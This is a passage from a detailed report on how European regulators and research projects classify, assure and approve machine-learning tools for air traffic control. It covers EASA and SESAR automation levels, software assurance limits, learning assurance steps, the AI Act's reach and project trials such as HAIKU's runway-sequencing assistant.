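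Most of the tools listed for 2035 also inform the controller but do not carry out decisions. They include automatic speech recognition, attention guidance and better trajectory prediction to find and resolve conflicts early. If they used machine learning, many would be EASA level 1A. Level 2 also needs a tool that proposes the best solution and a reliable way to send it to the aircraft. In 2025, pilots could not yet load data link clearances directly into the aircraft's systems.

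The change to trajectory-based operations, in which controllers and aircraft share detailed predictions of each flight's path, is planned for the same period and should supply part of what is missing. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2024), an earlier version of the plan, lists conflict tools that use data sent by the aircraft, and a first set of more complex data link clearances. Both would make SESAR level 2 more practical, with or without AI.

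In 2024, SESAR expected only marginal use of AI by 2030, in flow management and airport processes away from the runways. In the final 2025 edition, it expected AI to be introduced progressively, and in air traffic control operations as well. However, SESAR became more cautious about the next generation of control platforms. It had expected developers to make significant progress by 2030 on platforms designed for level 4, but the final edition refers to "level 2 and above". The target of level 4 by 2045 did not change, so more of the progress has to come after 2030.

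For AI-based tools, the 2035 and 2045 targets also depend on EASA. Its current limits on learned components would exclude many of the functions that matter most for safety. The Master Plan includes EASA rules and guidance for approving AI in its vision for 2045. If these arrive only then, they will be too late for approving the systems due to be operating by that date. CORDIS describes a newer project, EHRA, that identifies regulatory uncertainty at levels 3 and 4 as a critical gap. EHRA aims to give regulators a tested method for assessing how people and automation work together.

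The dates also turn the levels into stages to be reached in order. The original taxonomy was meant to help designers find the level that suited a particular task and airspace, and some of its examples favoured the lower level. A centre with many climbing and descending aircraft might still be better served by a less automated tool in 2035. The Master Plan allows for this at level 4, which it limits to certain phases of flight, but it sets no such limit for level 2.

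### The controller's future role

In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, IFATCA's SESAR coordinator, Marc Baumgartner, writes that the controller's role "remains ambiguous" in every edition of the Master Plan from 2012 to 2025. Depending on the concept, the controller disappears, becomes a kind of system manager with oversight functions, or is an essential member of a team of people and machines. Baumgartner thinks the industry has never decided which it wants. He adds that controllers are used to change, but that new tools have seldom delivered what was promised.

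The complaint is partly out of date. The 2025 edition goes beyond a general promise to keep humans at the centre by naming four roles and describing what a person does in each. But each role is tied to a level of automation, and together they don't describe a whole job. A controller who qualifies at 22 in 2026 would be 31 in 2035, when Europe is due to reach level 2, and 41 in 2045, when level 4 is due. Halfway through a career, this controller would have gone from making every decision to safeguarding a system that makes them, but would still have to act as supervisor or director whenever the system left its scope. Someone who joined in 2045 would have the same duties without ever having controlled traffic in the old way.

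SESAR promises training schemes to ensure that controllers gain and keep the skills they need, and intends to involve staff early in designing the new platforms. It also expects licences to change. Controllers now qualify for particular sectors, but in future their competence would depend on how well they operate the system, so they could work across a larger area. This would give providers more flexibility, but a controller could have to take over from the automation in a sector whose terrain, traffic flows and usual problems he or she knows less well.

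The plan's wording adds to the ambiguity. It describes people as "system components" in "joint and distributed cognitive systems", and a designer can replace a component. The second phrase is close to IFATCA's vocabulary, but IFATCA uses the idea to argue for keeping humans in control. The Joint Undertaking also plans to develop automation until it handles situations at least as well as when a human is involved, which gives controllers some reason to wonder how long the team will need them.

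Baumgartner considers liability the largest unresolved question. An earlier SESAR project, ALIAS, studied it, and he regards EASA's 2025 proposal on AI trustworthiness as a first approach to it. The official correspondence between the scales does not resolve the question. According to the Master Plan, humans and automation will "share responsibility" for safety and efficiency. A controller supervising a tool at SESAR level 3 would therefore share responsibility with it under the plan, but remain accountable for the whole operation under EASA's guidance for level 2B.

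## The evidence a ground system needs and who approves it

A tool needs approval before controllers can share responsibility with it. The evidence required depends on the tool's AI level and its software assurance level (SWAL), where SWAL 1 is the strictest.

### How the two scales combine

Issue 02 lists about 130 objectives, and EASA uses the AI level and the SWAL to determine which ones an applicant has to meet. The AI level mainly affects the objectives about people. For example, explanations for the controller become necessary at Level 1B, and most of the teamwork objectives apply only at Level 2B. The SWAL mainly affects how thoroughly the developer has to build and test the learned part. At the stricter SWALs, someone independent of the developer also has to check some objectives. At the lower SWALs, the applicant can decide whether to meet certain objectives.

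EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of how critical the application is. Even a Level 1A tool can be safety-critical.

The SWAL depends on both the software and how a control centre uses it. The service provider sets the level by working out what would happen if the software failed and what else would catch the failure. The same software can therefore need more evidence in one centre than in another.

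### What the assurance limits exclude

EASA currently accepts learned components only at SWAL 3 or 4. It says it excludes them from the stricter levels because there is little operational experience with its guidance and no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

The limit on machine learning is tighter on the ground than in the air. Airborne software levels run from A, the strictest, to D. EASA's table of objectives puts SWAL 2 in the same column as airborne Level C, but EASA accepts machine learning only at Level C. It gives the same reasons for both limits, so the difference may only mean that the two scales don't line up exactly. Even so, a ground manufacturer has less freedom to use machine learning than an avionics manufacturer with a comparable product.

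The limits rule out any learned component whose failure could directly cause a loss of separation that nothing else would prevent. They therefore exclude a system that runs a sector, and probably also a tactical adviser that controllers depend on in the last few minutes before a conflict. Delay forecasts, planning aids and trajectory predictions with a conventional fallback can stay within the limits. EUROCONTROL's spacing tool can too, if providers confirm its proposed SWAL 3.

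In conventional engineering, a critical function can sometimes consist of two independent components, each built to a lower level than a single component would need. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned component, so a developer cannot get round the limit by lowering two neural networks from SWAL 2 to SWAL 3 and having them compare answers. The rule is sensible because two models trained on the same records are likely to fail in the same cases.

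A conventional monitor outside the learned component is more promising. Ordinary code could test every turn the model proposes and block any that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other. That code would need SWAL 2, but a bad proposal from the model would do less harm, so the provider could argue that the model needs only SWAL 3. EASA lists monitoring with recovery through a traditional backup among its risk mitigations. This mitigation can cover gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but it can't make up for a weak safety assessment or poor information security.

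This approach limits the model to solutions that the conventional code can verify. The limit may not matter much for conflict resolution, because checking whether a turn is safe is easier than finding the best one.

EASA promised in 2024 to revisit the limits once it had more experience. No known later text relaxes them. EASA's September 2026 paper, which summarises both Proposed Issue 03 and the proposed rules, mentions no change.

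### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA uses learning assurance instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement. A model that predicts how far apart two aircraft will pass can illustrate its steps.

**Requirements and data.** The developer first writes down what the model must achieve and the conditions in which it must work, called its operational design domain. For this model, the domain might cover flight levels 290 to 410, 30 aircraft types and winds of up to 150 knots. The developer then sets quality requirements for the data and collects records that match the domain. If the records contain two million encounters but only 40 in winds above 120 knots, the developer has to find more of those or narrow the domain.

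The developer divides the data into three sets. The model learns its parameters from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to compare candidate models and settings, and keeps the test set aside until the final checks. If the developer keeps adjusting the model after looking at the test results, the test set gradually becomes part of the training and no longer shows how the model handles new traffic.

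**Training.** Before training, the developer documents the type of model, the learning algorithm, the cost function and the acceptable levels of bias and variance. Bias is error from a model that is too simple for the task, such as one that assumes all airliners climb alike. Variance is sensitivity to the particular training records. A model that has memorised individual flights has high variance and will do badly on new ones. Reducing one often increases the other, so EASA asks the developer to show how the choice of model balances them. For supervised models, EASA also asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible.

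**Verification.** The developer measures the trained model's performance on the test set and checks its behaviour against the requirements. EASA also distinguishes between stability and robustness. A stable model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so moving an aircraft by 50 metres should not change a predicted gap from 6 miles to 3. The developer has to check this across the whole operational design domain. A robust model still performs acceptably in adverse conditions, such as missing radar updates or unusual combinations of wind and weight.

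**Generalisation.** Good test results don't guarantee good results in service, so Issue 02 also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data. A simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a model makes errors in a fraction ê of n independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true error rate e satisfies:

e ≤ ê + √(ln 20 / 2n)

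If the model wrongly declares 100 of 50,000 conflicts safe, its observed error rate is 0.2%. The second term is about 0.55 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. An exact binomial calculation, which suits rare errors better, gives an upper limit of 0.24%. The two limits differ by a factor of about three, which is one reason developers and authorities need to agree on a method.

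Both calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the traffic the model will meet. Conflicts from the same afternoon share the same wind and storms, and often the same flights. If the 50,000 conflicts come from only 200 days, they contain much less information than 50,000 independent conflicts would, and neither formula accounts for this.

**Implementation.** The developer usually trains the model on powerful machines and then converts it to run on the centre's equipment. Compressing the parameters to save memory can change the output slightly, so a predicted gap of 5.1 miles might become 4.9. The developer therefore has to assess what the conversion changed and repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model.

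Developers who start from an off-the-shelf model also have to analyse whether its functions suit the task and prepare to deactivate those they don't need. This is feasible for a small image classifier but much harder for a general speech or language model, because its abilities share the same parameters and developers can't simply switch them off one by one.

EASA has tried to fill some of the gaps in method through research. It managed the two-year Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to comply with the learning assurance objectives. They studied generalisation, robustness, and the completeness and representativeness of data. EASA has published their final report, but the assurance limits remain.

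### One conflict adviser at two severities

One centre might give the Level 1B adviser that lists a turn and a climb for two crossing airliners to its planners, who use it 20 minutes ahead. A conventional detector still warns of conflicts, and the tactical controller still checks the traffic. If the adviser overlooks an aircraft, someone will probably notice in time, and the main result is extra work. The provider's assessment might put the adviser at SWAL 3.

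A second centre gives the same software to tactical controllers, who use it to look four minutes ahead. The centre has removed the old detector and allows more aircraft into the sector because the software saves time. If the software advises a bad turn, aircraft could now lose separation before anyone corrects it. In this example, the software is assigned SWAL 2.

EASA's table seems to leave several of the more mathematical objectives to the applicant's discretion at SWAL 3 and 4 but to require them at SWAL 2. On that reading, the two cases compare as follows:

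| Subject | Planning adviser, SWAL 3 | Tactical adviser, SWAL 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | EASA will consider it | EASA will not accept it for now |
| Performance on test data; stability and robustness of the trained model | Required | Required |
| Generalisation bounds, and their verification on test data (LM-04, LM-14) | Applicant's discretion | Required |
| Stability of the learning algorithm when the training data change (LM-11) | Applicant's discretion | Required |
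| Extra safety measures for remaining risk | Applicant assesses the need | More likely to be necessary |
| AI level and the explanations owed to the controller | 1B | 1B |

The last row shows that the AI level contributes little to this comparison. Controllers have full authority in both centres, and the software offers them the same two options. The second centre needs more evidence because its controllers have less time and fewer other protections.

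The table also shows why EASA stops at SWAL 3. The objectives that become compulsory at SWAL 2 include those with the least settled methods. A developer could voluntarily provide generalisation bounds for the planning adviser and gain experience with them where a mistake would do less harm. But the limits don't require this, so EASA may wait a long time for the experience it wants.

The second centre could keep the conventional detector, reduce the traffic or add the code that blocks unsafe turns. Each change might bring the adviser down to SWAL 3, but it would also take away some of the capacity that made the adviser attractive.

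### The provider's case for a change

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs providers of air traffic management and air navigation services. Under it, installing even an approved tool in a control centre is a change to the provider's "functional system" (its people, procedures and equipment). The provider must notify its competent authority, normally the national one, of the change. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider must wait for approval before using the tool.

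A provider of air traffic services has to make a safety assessment that identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria and shows that the changed system will meet them. For a learned component, EASA also requires the provider and its supplier to identify how the model can fail, analyse what happens when inputs lie outside its operational design domain, and deal with the sources of uncertainty.

Safety engineers don't normally give conventional software a probability of failure. They assume a rigorous development process has made serious errors unlikely enough. With a learned model, however, tests produce an error rate, and EASA wants metrics that yield a probability for each relevant kind of failure. EASA's guidance on the regulation already tells providers to allow for uncertainty when they compare a risk with their safety criteria. In the earlier example, a provider should therefore not base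 its case on the measured 0.2% alone, because the true rate may be higher.

EASA's overall test is whether the risk is no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. This is easier to apply to the climb-rate predictor, which replaces an existing calculation, than to a conflict adviser that takes on work controllers used to do. For the adviser, the provider would have to know how often controllers miss conflicts or choose poor solutions without it, and few centres are likely to have that figure for every kind of traffic.

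Providers of other services, such as weather forecasts, navigation signals or surveillance data, carry out a lighter "safety support assessment". They have to show that the service behaves as specified, and only as specified, in the specified context, but not that aircraft will remain safely apart.

Suppose a weather provider uses a learned model to forecast thunderstorms. Its assessment might show that the model detects 95% of storms an hour ahead in the region it covers. The air traffic provider that uses the forecast would then decide whether 95% is good enough for the conflict adviser. This division makes sense because the weather provider doesn't know what controllers do with the forecast. But the condition "only as specified" is hard for a learned model to meet, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is difficult to describe in advance.

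Providers have to keep collecting evidence after the tool enters service. They should set target values and evaluation periods in advance and use recorded data to check whether the design assumptions still hold. For the adviser, one assumption might be that controllers reject at least half of its poor proposals. If the recordings showed that they rejected only one in ten, the original safety case would no longer hold, even if the model performed as before.

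EASA believes the existing air traffic regulations already "open the path" to Levels 1 and 2. It expects to adapt the supporting material on software assurance, monitoring and the training of technical staff. For airline operations, it says Level 2B in particular is likely to require new procedures and crew rules, but it doesn't single out 2B for air traffic control. That seems optimistic, since a controller at 2B also gives up some authority. The later rulemaking plan does include the regulation on controller licensing.

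### Approving the equipment and its designer

The tool itself follows a separate legal route, under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768, the source of the three forms of approval for ground equipment: certificate, declaration and statement of compliance. The conflict adviser needs a certificate because it supports separation. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or produce the equipment. For the conflict adviser, the full route has three decisions:

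| Subject of the decision | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's competence and procedures | Manufacturer | EASA |
| The adviser as a piece of equipment | Manufacturer | EASA, by certificate |
| The adviser's use in a particular centre | Air traffic service provider | The provider's competent authority |

Until September 2028, providers may use a statement of compliance for the adviser instead of a certificate. This puts more of the burden on providers and national authorities during the years when the first machine-learning tools may arrive.

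The manufacturer of a certified adviser can show that it performs well within a stated domain, but the provider has to show that the sector lies within that domain and that its controllers can use the adviser safely. If the manufacturer tested the adviser with up to 15 aircraft and the sector regularly handles 20, the certificate provides only part of the evidence the provider needs.

Retraining is a harder problem because it could give a certified product different parameters in every control centre, even if all the hand-written code were identical. EUROCONTROL's spacing models, for example, need new training at each airport. If the parameters are part of the approved design, every retraining is a design change. If they are local settings, the provider has to produce the evidence for the most important component. For aircraft, EASA has said it may need guidance on which AI data belong to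 the approved design and which changes count as major. Ground equipment raises the same questions, but EASA has so far left the adaptation for ground equipment to the second stage of rulemaking.

Under Issue 02, organisations should also adapt their procedures to AI, make their systems auditable and set up an AI ethics review board. Training should reach everyone involved, including senior managers, instructors and inspectors. Information security needs attention from the start of development. An attacker could tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or construct inputs that take so long to process that the system stops responding, even if it never gives a wrong answer.

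All of this requires inspectors who can judge the evidence. EASA's September 2026 paper advises authorities to hold early technical talks with applicants and to consider what expertise and access to data they need. It also proposes that an AI tool an organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the evidence should match the risk. A program that drafts test cases for engineers to review could therefore be used without qualification, but one that decides by itself which tests to skip could not.

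### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic control

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) apply only indirectly to a conflict adviser. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation on aviation safety so that lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components, including those in air traffic management.

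Most of the requirements have a rough counterpart in EASA's guidance:

| Requirement in the AI Act | Nearest counterpart in EASA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety assessment before and during service |
| Data governance | Data requirements in learning assurance |
| Documentation and record-keeping | Development evidence and operational recordings |
| Transparency | Explainability |
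| Human oversight | Human factors, and the authority attached to each AI level |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Verification of the model, and information security |

The match is close enough for EASA to build on what it already has, and a manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same property twice under two sets of rules. The drawback is delay, because the requirements have no practical force for a control centre until lawmakers write them into aviation rules.

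EASA plans this work in four parts. It first proposes a general framework and then the supporting guidance. Third, it adapts the rules for the areas named in Article 108, including the air traffic regulations. Finally, it adapts the rules for other areas, such as aerodromes.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which received the Council's final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are largely cosmetic and that the EU has mainly bought itself time.

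The new dates have no confirmed effect on aviation dates. They don't set a deadline for a provider or a manufacturer of ground equipment, because the high-risk requirements apply to air traffic control only through aviation rules. They may ease the pressure on EASA to finish quickly. The Commission's original proposal also listed the Basic Regulation among the laws to amend, so the final text may have changed which aviation rules must reflect the Act.

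### The 2025 proposal and its reception

NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposal under this plan, covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems at Levels 1 and 2. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while benefiting innovation and efficiency. The agency wants a single framework that it can later extend to areas outside Article 108.

In 2024 EASA planned to begin with a "Part-AI", a set of rules for all of aviation, together with guidance on how to comply. The 2025 notice instead proposes detailed specifications, which EASA can adopt itself and update more easily as methods improve. These will matter most to air traffic control once the regulations on providers and ground equipment refer to them. The second proposal is meant to add those references.

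AIN reported that EASA opened the consultation for three months, but it closed only in March 2026, so EASA evidently extended the deadline. EASA's replies were still outstanding in September, according to Ryan. No individual response from an air navigation provider, a manufacturer or a controllers' association has come to light, nor has any EASA answer to one. The pilots' objection to giving AI even limited authority and Baumgartner's view of the notice as a first approach to liability come from statements made outside the consultation, so they don't show what the wider industry asked EASA to change.

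The second proposal, planned for 2026, was also still unpublished in September, and no publication is known since then. For air traffic control it is the more difficult of the two, because it will have to fit AI into the rules on software assurance, equipment certificates and controller licences. Many of those details depend on the framework that EASA is still revising in response to comments.

Related rules are also changing. From December 2025 to March 2026, EASA consulted on a separate update of the specifications for ground equipment. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) adds a task to align the rules for service providers with new EU legislation on managing European airspace, and another round of work on the guidance for ground equipment. EASA also makes simplification a priority in the plan and expects it to reduce the number of new regulatory texts. That could favour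 short amendments that refer to the general specifications, rather than a separate set of AI rules for control centres.

Until the second proposal becomes law, a manufacturer can still apply for approval of a learned tool under the existing regulations. But the applicant has to negotiate much of the evidence case by case, and another manufacturer with a similar product can't be sure of getting the same answer.

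### The machine-learning standard

Aviation authorities often rely on industry standards for the detailed methods behind their rules. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, is developing one for machine learning with the engineering organisation SAE International. It is called ED-324, or ARP6983. Their joint group began work in 2019, with European chairs from Airbus and Thales, and covers both ground and airborne equipment. The group wants authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that developers who follow it don't have to defend every method from first principles.

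According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the group released a mature draft for consultation in summer 2025 and received extensive comments. EASA then cited the draft in NPA 2025-07. The group has since worked through the comments and reports strong agreement on the technical content. This response is the clearest sign so far of how industry has received the approach, although it concerns the standard and not EASA's proposal.

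Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE's target was the end of that year. By August, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and the date in the annual report was later still, in the third quarter. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

Even on that schedule, important parts will come later. EUROCAE plans a report on human factors for the end of 2026, but supporting information, worked examples of the standard's use and an analysis of what it lacks for reinforcement learning are due only in June 2027. A developer using supervised learning for a planning adviser may soon have a recognised method to follow, but one using reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a tool to separate traffic will probably have to wait longer and would still face the SWAL limits.

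## How research projects have classified and tested controller tools

Research projects are applying EASA's levels to prototypes, although the rules and standards are unfinished. The researchers or developers choose the levels, and EASA is not known to have confirmed any of them. EASA itself has so far published classifications for only two air traffic control tools, EUROCONTROL's climb-rate predictor and its spacing tool, both in Issue 02.

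Projects rate a prototype's maturity using technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in operation). At TRL 4 the components work in a laboratory, and at TRL 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting such as a high-fidelity simulator. Many research projects go no further than TRL 6, so they end before anyone has to approve the tool.

### HUCAN's criticism of certification methods

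HUCAN, the SESAR project on certification, ran from September 2023 to February 2026 on a budget of just under €1 million, according to SESAR JU.

The project began by reviewing existing methods. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues assessed EASA's guidance, the AI Act, the draft machine-learning standard and several general AI standards against nine criteria, including safety, accountability and human factors. Their main finding is a "human gap", meaning that the methods treat trust, accountability and human-machine interaction as principles, when applicants should have to demonstrate them. They also found that developers know much more about a model's limits than the regulators and operators who have to judge it.

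Traditional safety analysis has a related weakness. A fault tree traces an accident back to failed components, so it can easily miss the problem when a busy controller accepts a poor turn suggested by a tool that is working as designed.

The criticism is a little hard on EASA, whose Issue 02 contains 34 human factors objectives. But those objectives aren't binding, and many call for a capability without specifying how to measure it. In HUCAN's later comparison of Issue 02 with SESAR's project handbook, Lanzi and colleagues found that SESAR had more mature methods for assessing human factors. But SESAR's process had no direct counterpart to learning assurance, so a project could complete all of SESAR's steps and still lack the evidence about data and training that EASA expects.

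HUCAN also applied both sets of levels to four concepts for using airspace more flexibly. The team had trouble classifying decision support and functions that detect or predict. These functions fall on either side of the boundary between EASA levels 1A and 1B, and EASA's own corrosion example leaves that boundary unclear.

Lanzi and colleagues still want to base the amount of certification work on levels of automation and on how critical the system's functions are. They also want approval to depend on the specific site where a tool will operate. EU rules already do this in part by making each provider assess its own changes.

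An expert group that included EASA reviewed the project's final method and found it sound and useful, but developers in the group had difficulty applying it and asked for practical guidelines.

### A runway-sequencing assistant

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) describe the most detailed application of HUCAN's method in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*. They assessed the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which another European project, HAIKU, built for tower controllers at Alicante airport in Spain. The airport has not put ISA into operation.

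Arrivals and departures at Alicante share one runway. Suppose a departure is due to take off between two arrivals, but the second arrival is approaching too fast. ISA detects this earlier than a controller normally would and moves that arrival ahead of the departure on the electronic flight strips, which show the order of runway use. The changed sequence numbers blink for ten seconds beside a short reason, such as "approaching too fast". A controller who disagrees clicks on the departing flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA changes the order back. If the controller does nothing, the new order stays.

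ISA uses machine learning only to predict how many seconds remain until each arrival lands. HAIKU's team trained one model for each runway direction on about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. Conventional optimisation software then works out the sequence from those predictions, taxi times, take-off slots and wake categories.

Stroeve and colleagues put ISA at EASA level 2A and SESAR level 2 because the controller has full authority and receives a specific solution that he or she may reject. But this is also true at EASA level 1B. In their summary of level 2A, the system also implements the action, whereas at Alicante the controller would give every clearance by radio.

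The best argument for 2A is that ISA rearranges the strips without waiting for approval. In one of the paper's scenarios, an arrival is running late, so ISA moves a departure ahead of it while the controller is looking at something near the runway. The controller misses the blinking, follows the new order on the strips and clears the departure after a delay. By then the arrival is so close that its crew has to break off the landing. Even in this case, aircraft act only on the controller's instructions, so 1B fits better. An applicant who was unsure would have to choose 2A under EASA's rule for doubtful cases.

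Drawing the system boundary around the learned model alone would lower the level further, because that model only predicts landing times, which is level 1A. The optimiser that proposes the sequence contains no machine learning. The same product could arguably have any of three levels, depending on the boundary and on how one regards the strips.

ISA was one of six HAIKU tools, and the project gave each of them an EASA level:

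| HAIKU tool | EASA level | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard for analysing incidents at London Luton Airport | 1A | 7 |
| Chatbot that helps passengers avoid outbreaks of disease in airports | 1A | 6 |
| Cockpit assistant for startled pilots | 1B | 5 |
| ISA | 2A | 5–6 |
| Cockpit assistant for choosing an alternative airport | 2A/2B | 4 |
| Traffic coordinator for drones and air taxis | 3A | 2 |

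The tools become less mature as the level rises. The 3A coordinator contained no AI. Researchers used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the system, so the 3A level describes the planned tool. The entry "2A/2B" conflicts with EASA's rule that each system gets one level.

Stroeve and colleagues chose ISA partly because, as a level 2A tool, it would test their method harder than the 1A tools. They also had close access to HAIKU. This doesn't mean they inflated ISA's level, but no independent body checked it.

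### What the ISA simulations tested

HAIKU held eight sessions with tower controllers in a full-scale training simulator. Stroeve and colleagues estimate the effort for these simulations at 90 days for eight people. By comparison, a structured hazard workshop took seven people one day, and checking the design against 95 human factors requirements took six people one day.

The team turned some of EASA's objectives into tests. For HF-05, ISA had to recognise when a controller had created a poor sequence and suggest a better one. For EXP-15, explanations had to appear with minimal delay and offer more detail on request. HF-05 belongs to level 2B, so the team tested more than EASA would require at ISA's assigned level.

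Controllers found ISA useful as an extra safety net and liked the clarity of its explanations. However, the explanations sometimes came too late, and some sequences were too cautious and wasted runway time.

The researchers rated ISA in seven areas as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, often giving a range because the evidence was uncertain. They rated safety, human factors, resilience and accountability as at least tolerable. Responsibility and liability might be unacceptable, partly because a controller could be liable for an incident that followed bad advice. The assessment of accountability and responsibility relied on an interview with one company director who knew ISA.

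The simulations do not resolve the problem of over-reliance. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding deliberately wrong advice to future sessions to test whether controllers catch it. Eight sessions would be too few to settle this. Even if each session contained one planted error and controllers caught all eight, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/8)).

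The predictor also learned from simulated flights before the team tested ISA in a simulator. Good results there are weak evidence that ISA would handle unusual winds or military aircraft with unfamiliar speeds. EASA's learning assurance would require data that represent real traffic, and the researchers likewise recommend developing the predictor with operational data.

They conclude that ISA has completed TRL 5 but not TRL 6. Among other improvements, they suggest displaying a confidence level for ISA's advice and having controllers regularly work without it to maintain their skills. They also consider adapting the advice to each controller's style, an approach MAHALO's participants liked. But they warn that this could reduce safety and increase liability, because controllers on the same team might work with different margins of risk.

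### SafeTeam's regulatory review

SafeTeam, another EU-funded project, had aviation authorities review three digital assistants during development. EASA's recorded role was small, with three representatives attending the opening workshop in February 2023, according to SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025). The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then reviewed a tool for controllers and one for pilots, and Spain's authority, AESA, reviewed one for drone operators.

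According to CORDIS, the controllers' tool builds on Victor5, an assistant from the company DataBeacon. It forecasts how complex en-route traffic will be and ran in a shadow environment. SafeTeam did not give it an EASA level. A forecast alone would be level 1A, but the review also mentions "advisory tactical interventions", which would make it 1B.

The CAA found that the tool did not show how uncertain its forecasts were, could not detect whether they were becoming less accurate over time, and made no allowance for differences in procedures between the London and Scottish control regions. Under Issue 02, the first two gaps would be a problem at any level, because EASA's objectives on confidence and monitoring apply from 1A upward. The review ran alongside the developers' work, so they could fix some problems during the project.

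The CAA noted that authorities have no dedicated approval route for a forecasting tool that only advises. It considers certification more urgent once a tool does more than advise and becomes central to safety. This seems reasonable for a planning forecast, but it could underestimate the need to certify a tool like EUROCONTROL's spacing display, because controllers cannot check the distances it shows.

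The pilots' tool predicts unstable approaches, where an aircraft is not properly set up for landing. It displays a warning but suggests no correction, so it would be level 1A. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise such approaches and know what to do, which raises doubts about whether they need the tool.

The drone tool estimates the risk of a mid-air collision and proposes other routes, which suggests level 1B. It colours areas blue where it has too little traffic data to know the risk. AESA is concerned that users may think these areas are safe.

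SafeTeam concluded that it would be "premature to establish a regulatory position" on any of the assistants, and that experts should carry out a formal review closer to live trials. Another applicant therefore could not cite the project as a precedent, but it does show what regulators ask about early on.

### Learned advice and expert judgement

A SESAR trial at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, compared advice learned from controllers with advice based on expert judgement. It was part of JARVIS, a project led by Collins Aerospace that is developing assistants for cockpits, control centres and airports. The target for the controllers' assistant is technology readiness level (TRL) 4, according to CORDIS. SESAR JU lists EUROCONTROL and several service providers among the partners, including ENAIRE in Spain and ENAV in Italy.

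Each controller had a valid en-route radar licence and more than ten years of experience, according to ENAC (2025). All of them used TESLA, an Airbus tool that detects conflicts and can propose conflict-free clearances. The tool under test, CORA, ranks TESLA's proposals by what controllers tend to prefer. Over three days, the controllers worked under three conditions:

| Condition | Support for the controller |
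|---|---|
| Reference | TESLA without CORA |
| Expert judgement | TESLA, with CORA's ranking based on experts' views |
| AI | TESLA, with CORA's ranking learned from controllers' real decisions |

The expert-judgement condition is the most valuable part of the design. Without it, the researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement under the AI condition came from the AI's ranking or simply from having a ranked list.

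The reference condition is less clear. ENAC first said that it used TESLA only for conflict detection, but later said that it used "only TESLA features" (ENAC, 2025), which could include TESLA's own solutions. The comparison measures the value of advice in general if controllers had no solutions in the reference condition, or the value of the ranking if they had an unranked list.

The project is not known to have given the tool an EASA level. With the learned ranking, the tool would be 1B, because it helps controllers choose between options. With the expert ranking, it would have no EASA level under Issue 02, although controllers would do the same work with the same kind of list. Both versions fit SESAR level 1. If clicking on a proposal also sent the clearance to the aircraft, the learned version would be 2A and both versions would move towards SESAR level 2.

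ENAC held sessions in early and late March 2025, later calling the first a dry run, and planned another for May. It promised results by the end of the year, but no measurements have been found. Any measurements will reveal little about workload in a real sector, because the simulation automated the pilots and the coordination with neighbouring sectors. Few trials of this kind are large. MAHALO involved 35 controllers according to one account by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, and 36 according to another.

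A tool that learns from controllers' decisions can also preserve outdated habits, such as avoiding the closed military area in the earlier example. Controllers may welcome its advice because it is familiar, so their approval would not reveal the problem.

TADA, another SESAR project, takes a similar approach to arrivals. Its assistant learns from past controller decisions how to achieve the landing sequence that a planning tool proposes. According to CORDIS, the final validation was due to begin after April 2026. The assistant would also be level 1B if it only advises.

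### Shared control and dynamic allocation

ASTAIR, led by ENAC, applies higher levels of automation to aircraft taxiing. ENAC's *ASTAIR project* (2025) reports five days of simulation in May 2025, with scenarios from Paris Charles de Gaulle and Amsterdam Schiphol that included unexpected events. The simulations were meant to gather feedback on how people and automation worked together, not to measure performance, so they provide no evidence that shared control is safer or faster.

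ENAC does not give the system an EASA level. If the system uses machine learning and carries out the route that controllers choose for each aircraft, it would be 2A. It would be 2B if it also chose routes by itself and could renegotiate the division of work.

An override is more useful on a taxiway than in the air. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots (about 10 metres a second) stops within about 50 metres if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A controller who notices a mistake can therefore often stop the aircraft first and work out a solution afterwards, except where stopping is itself dangerous, such as on an active runway.

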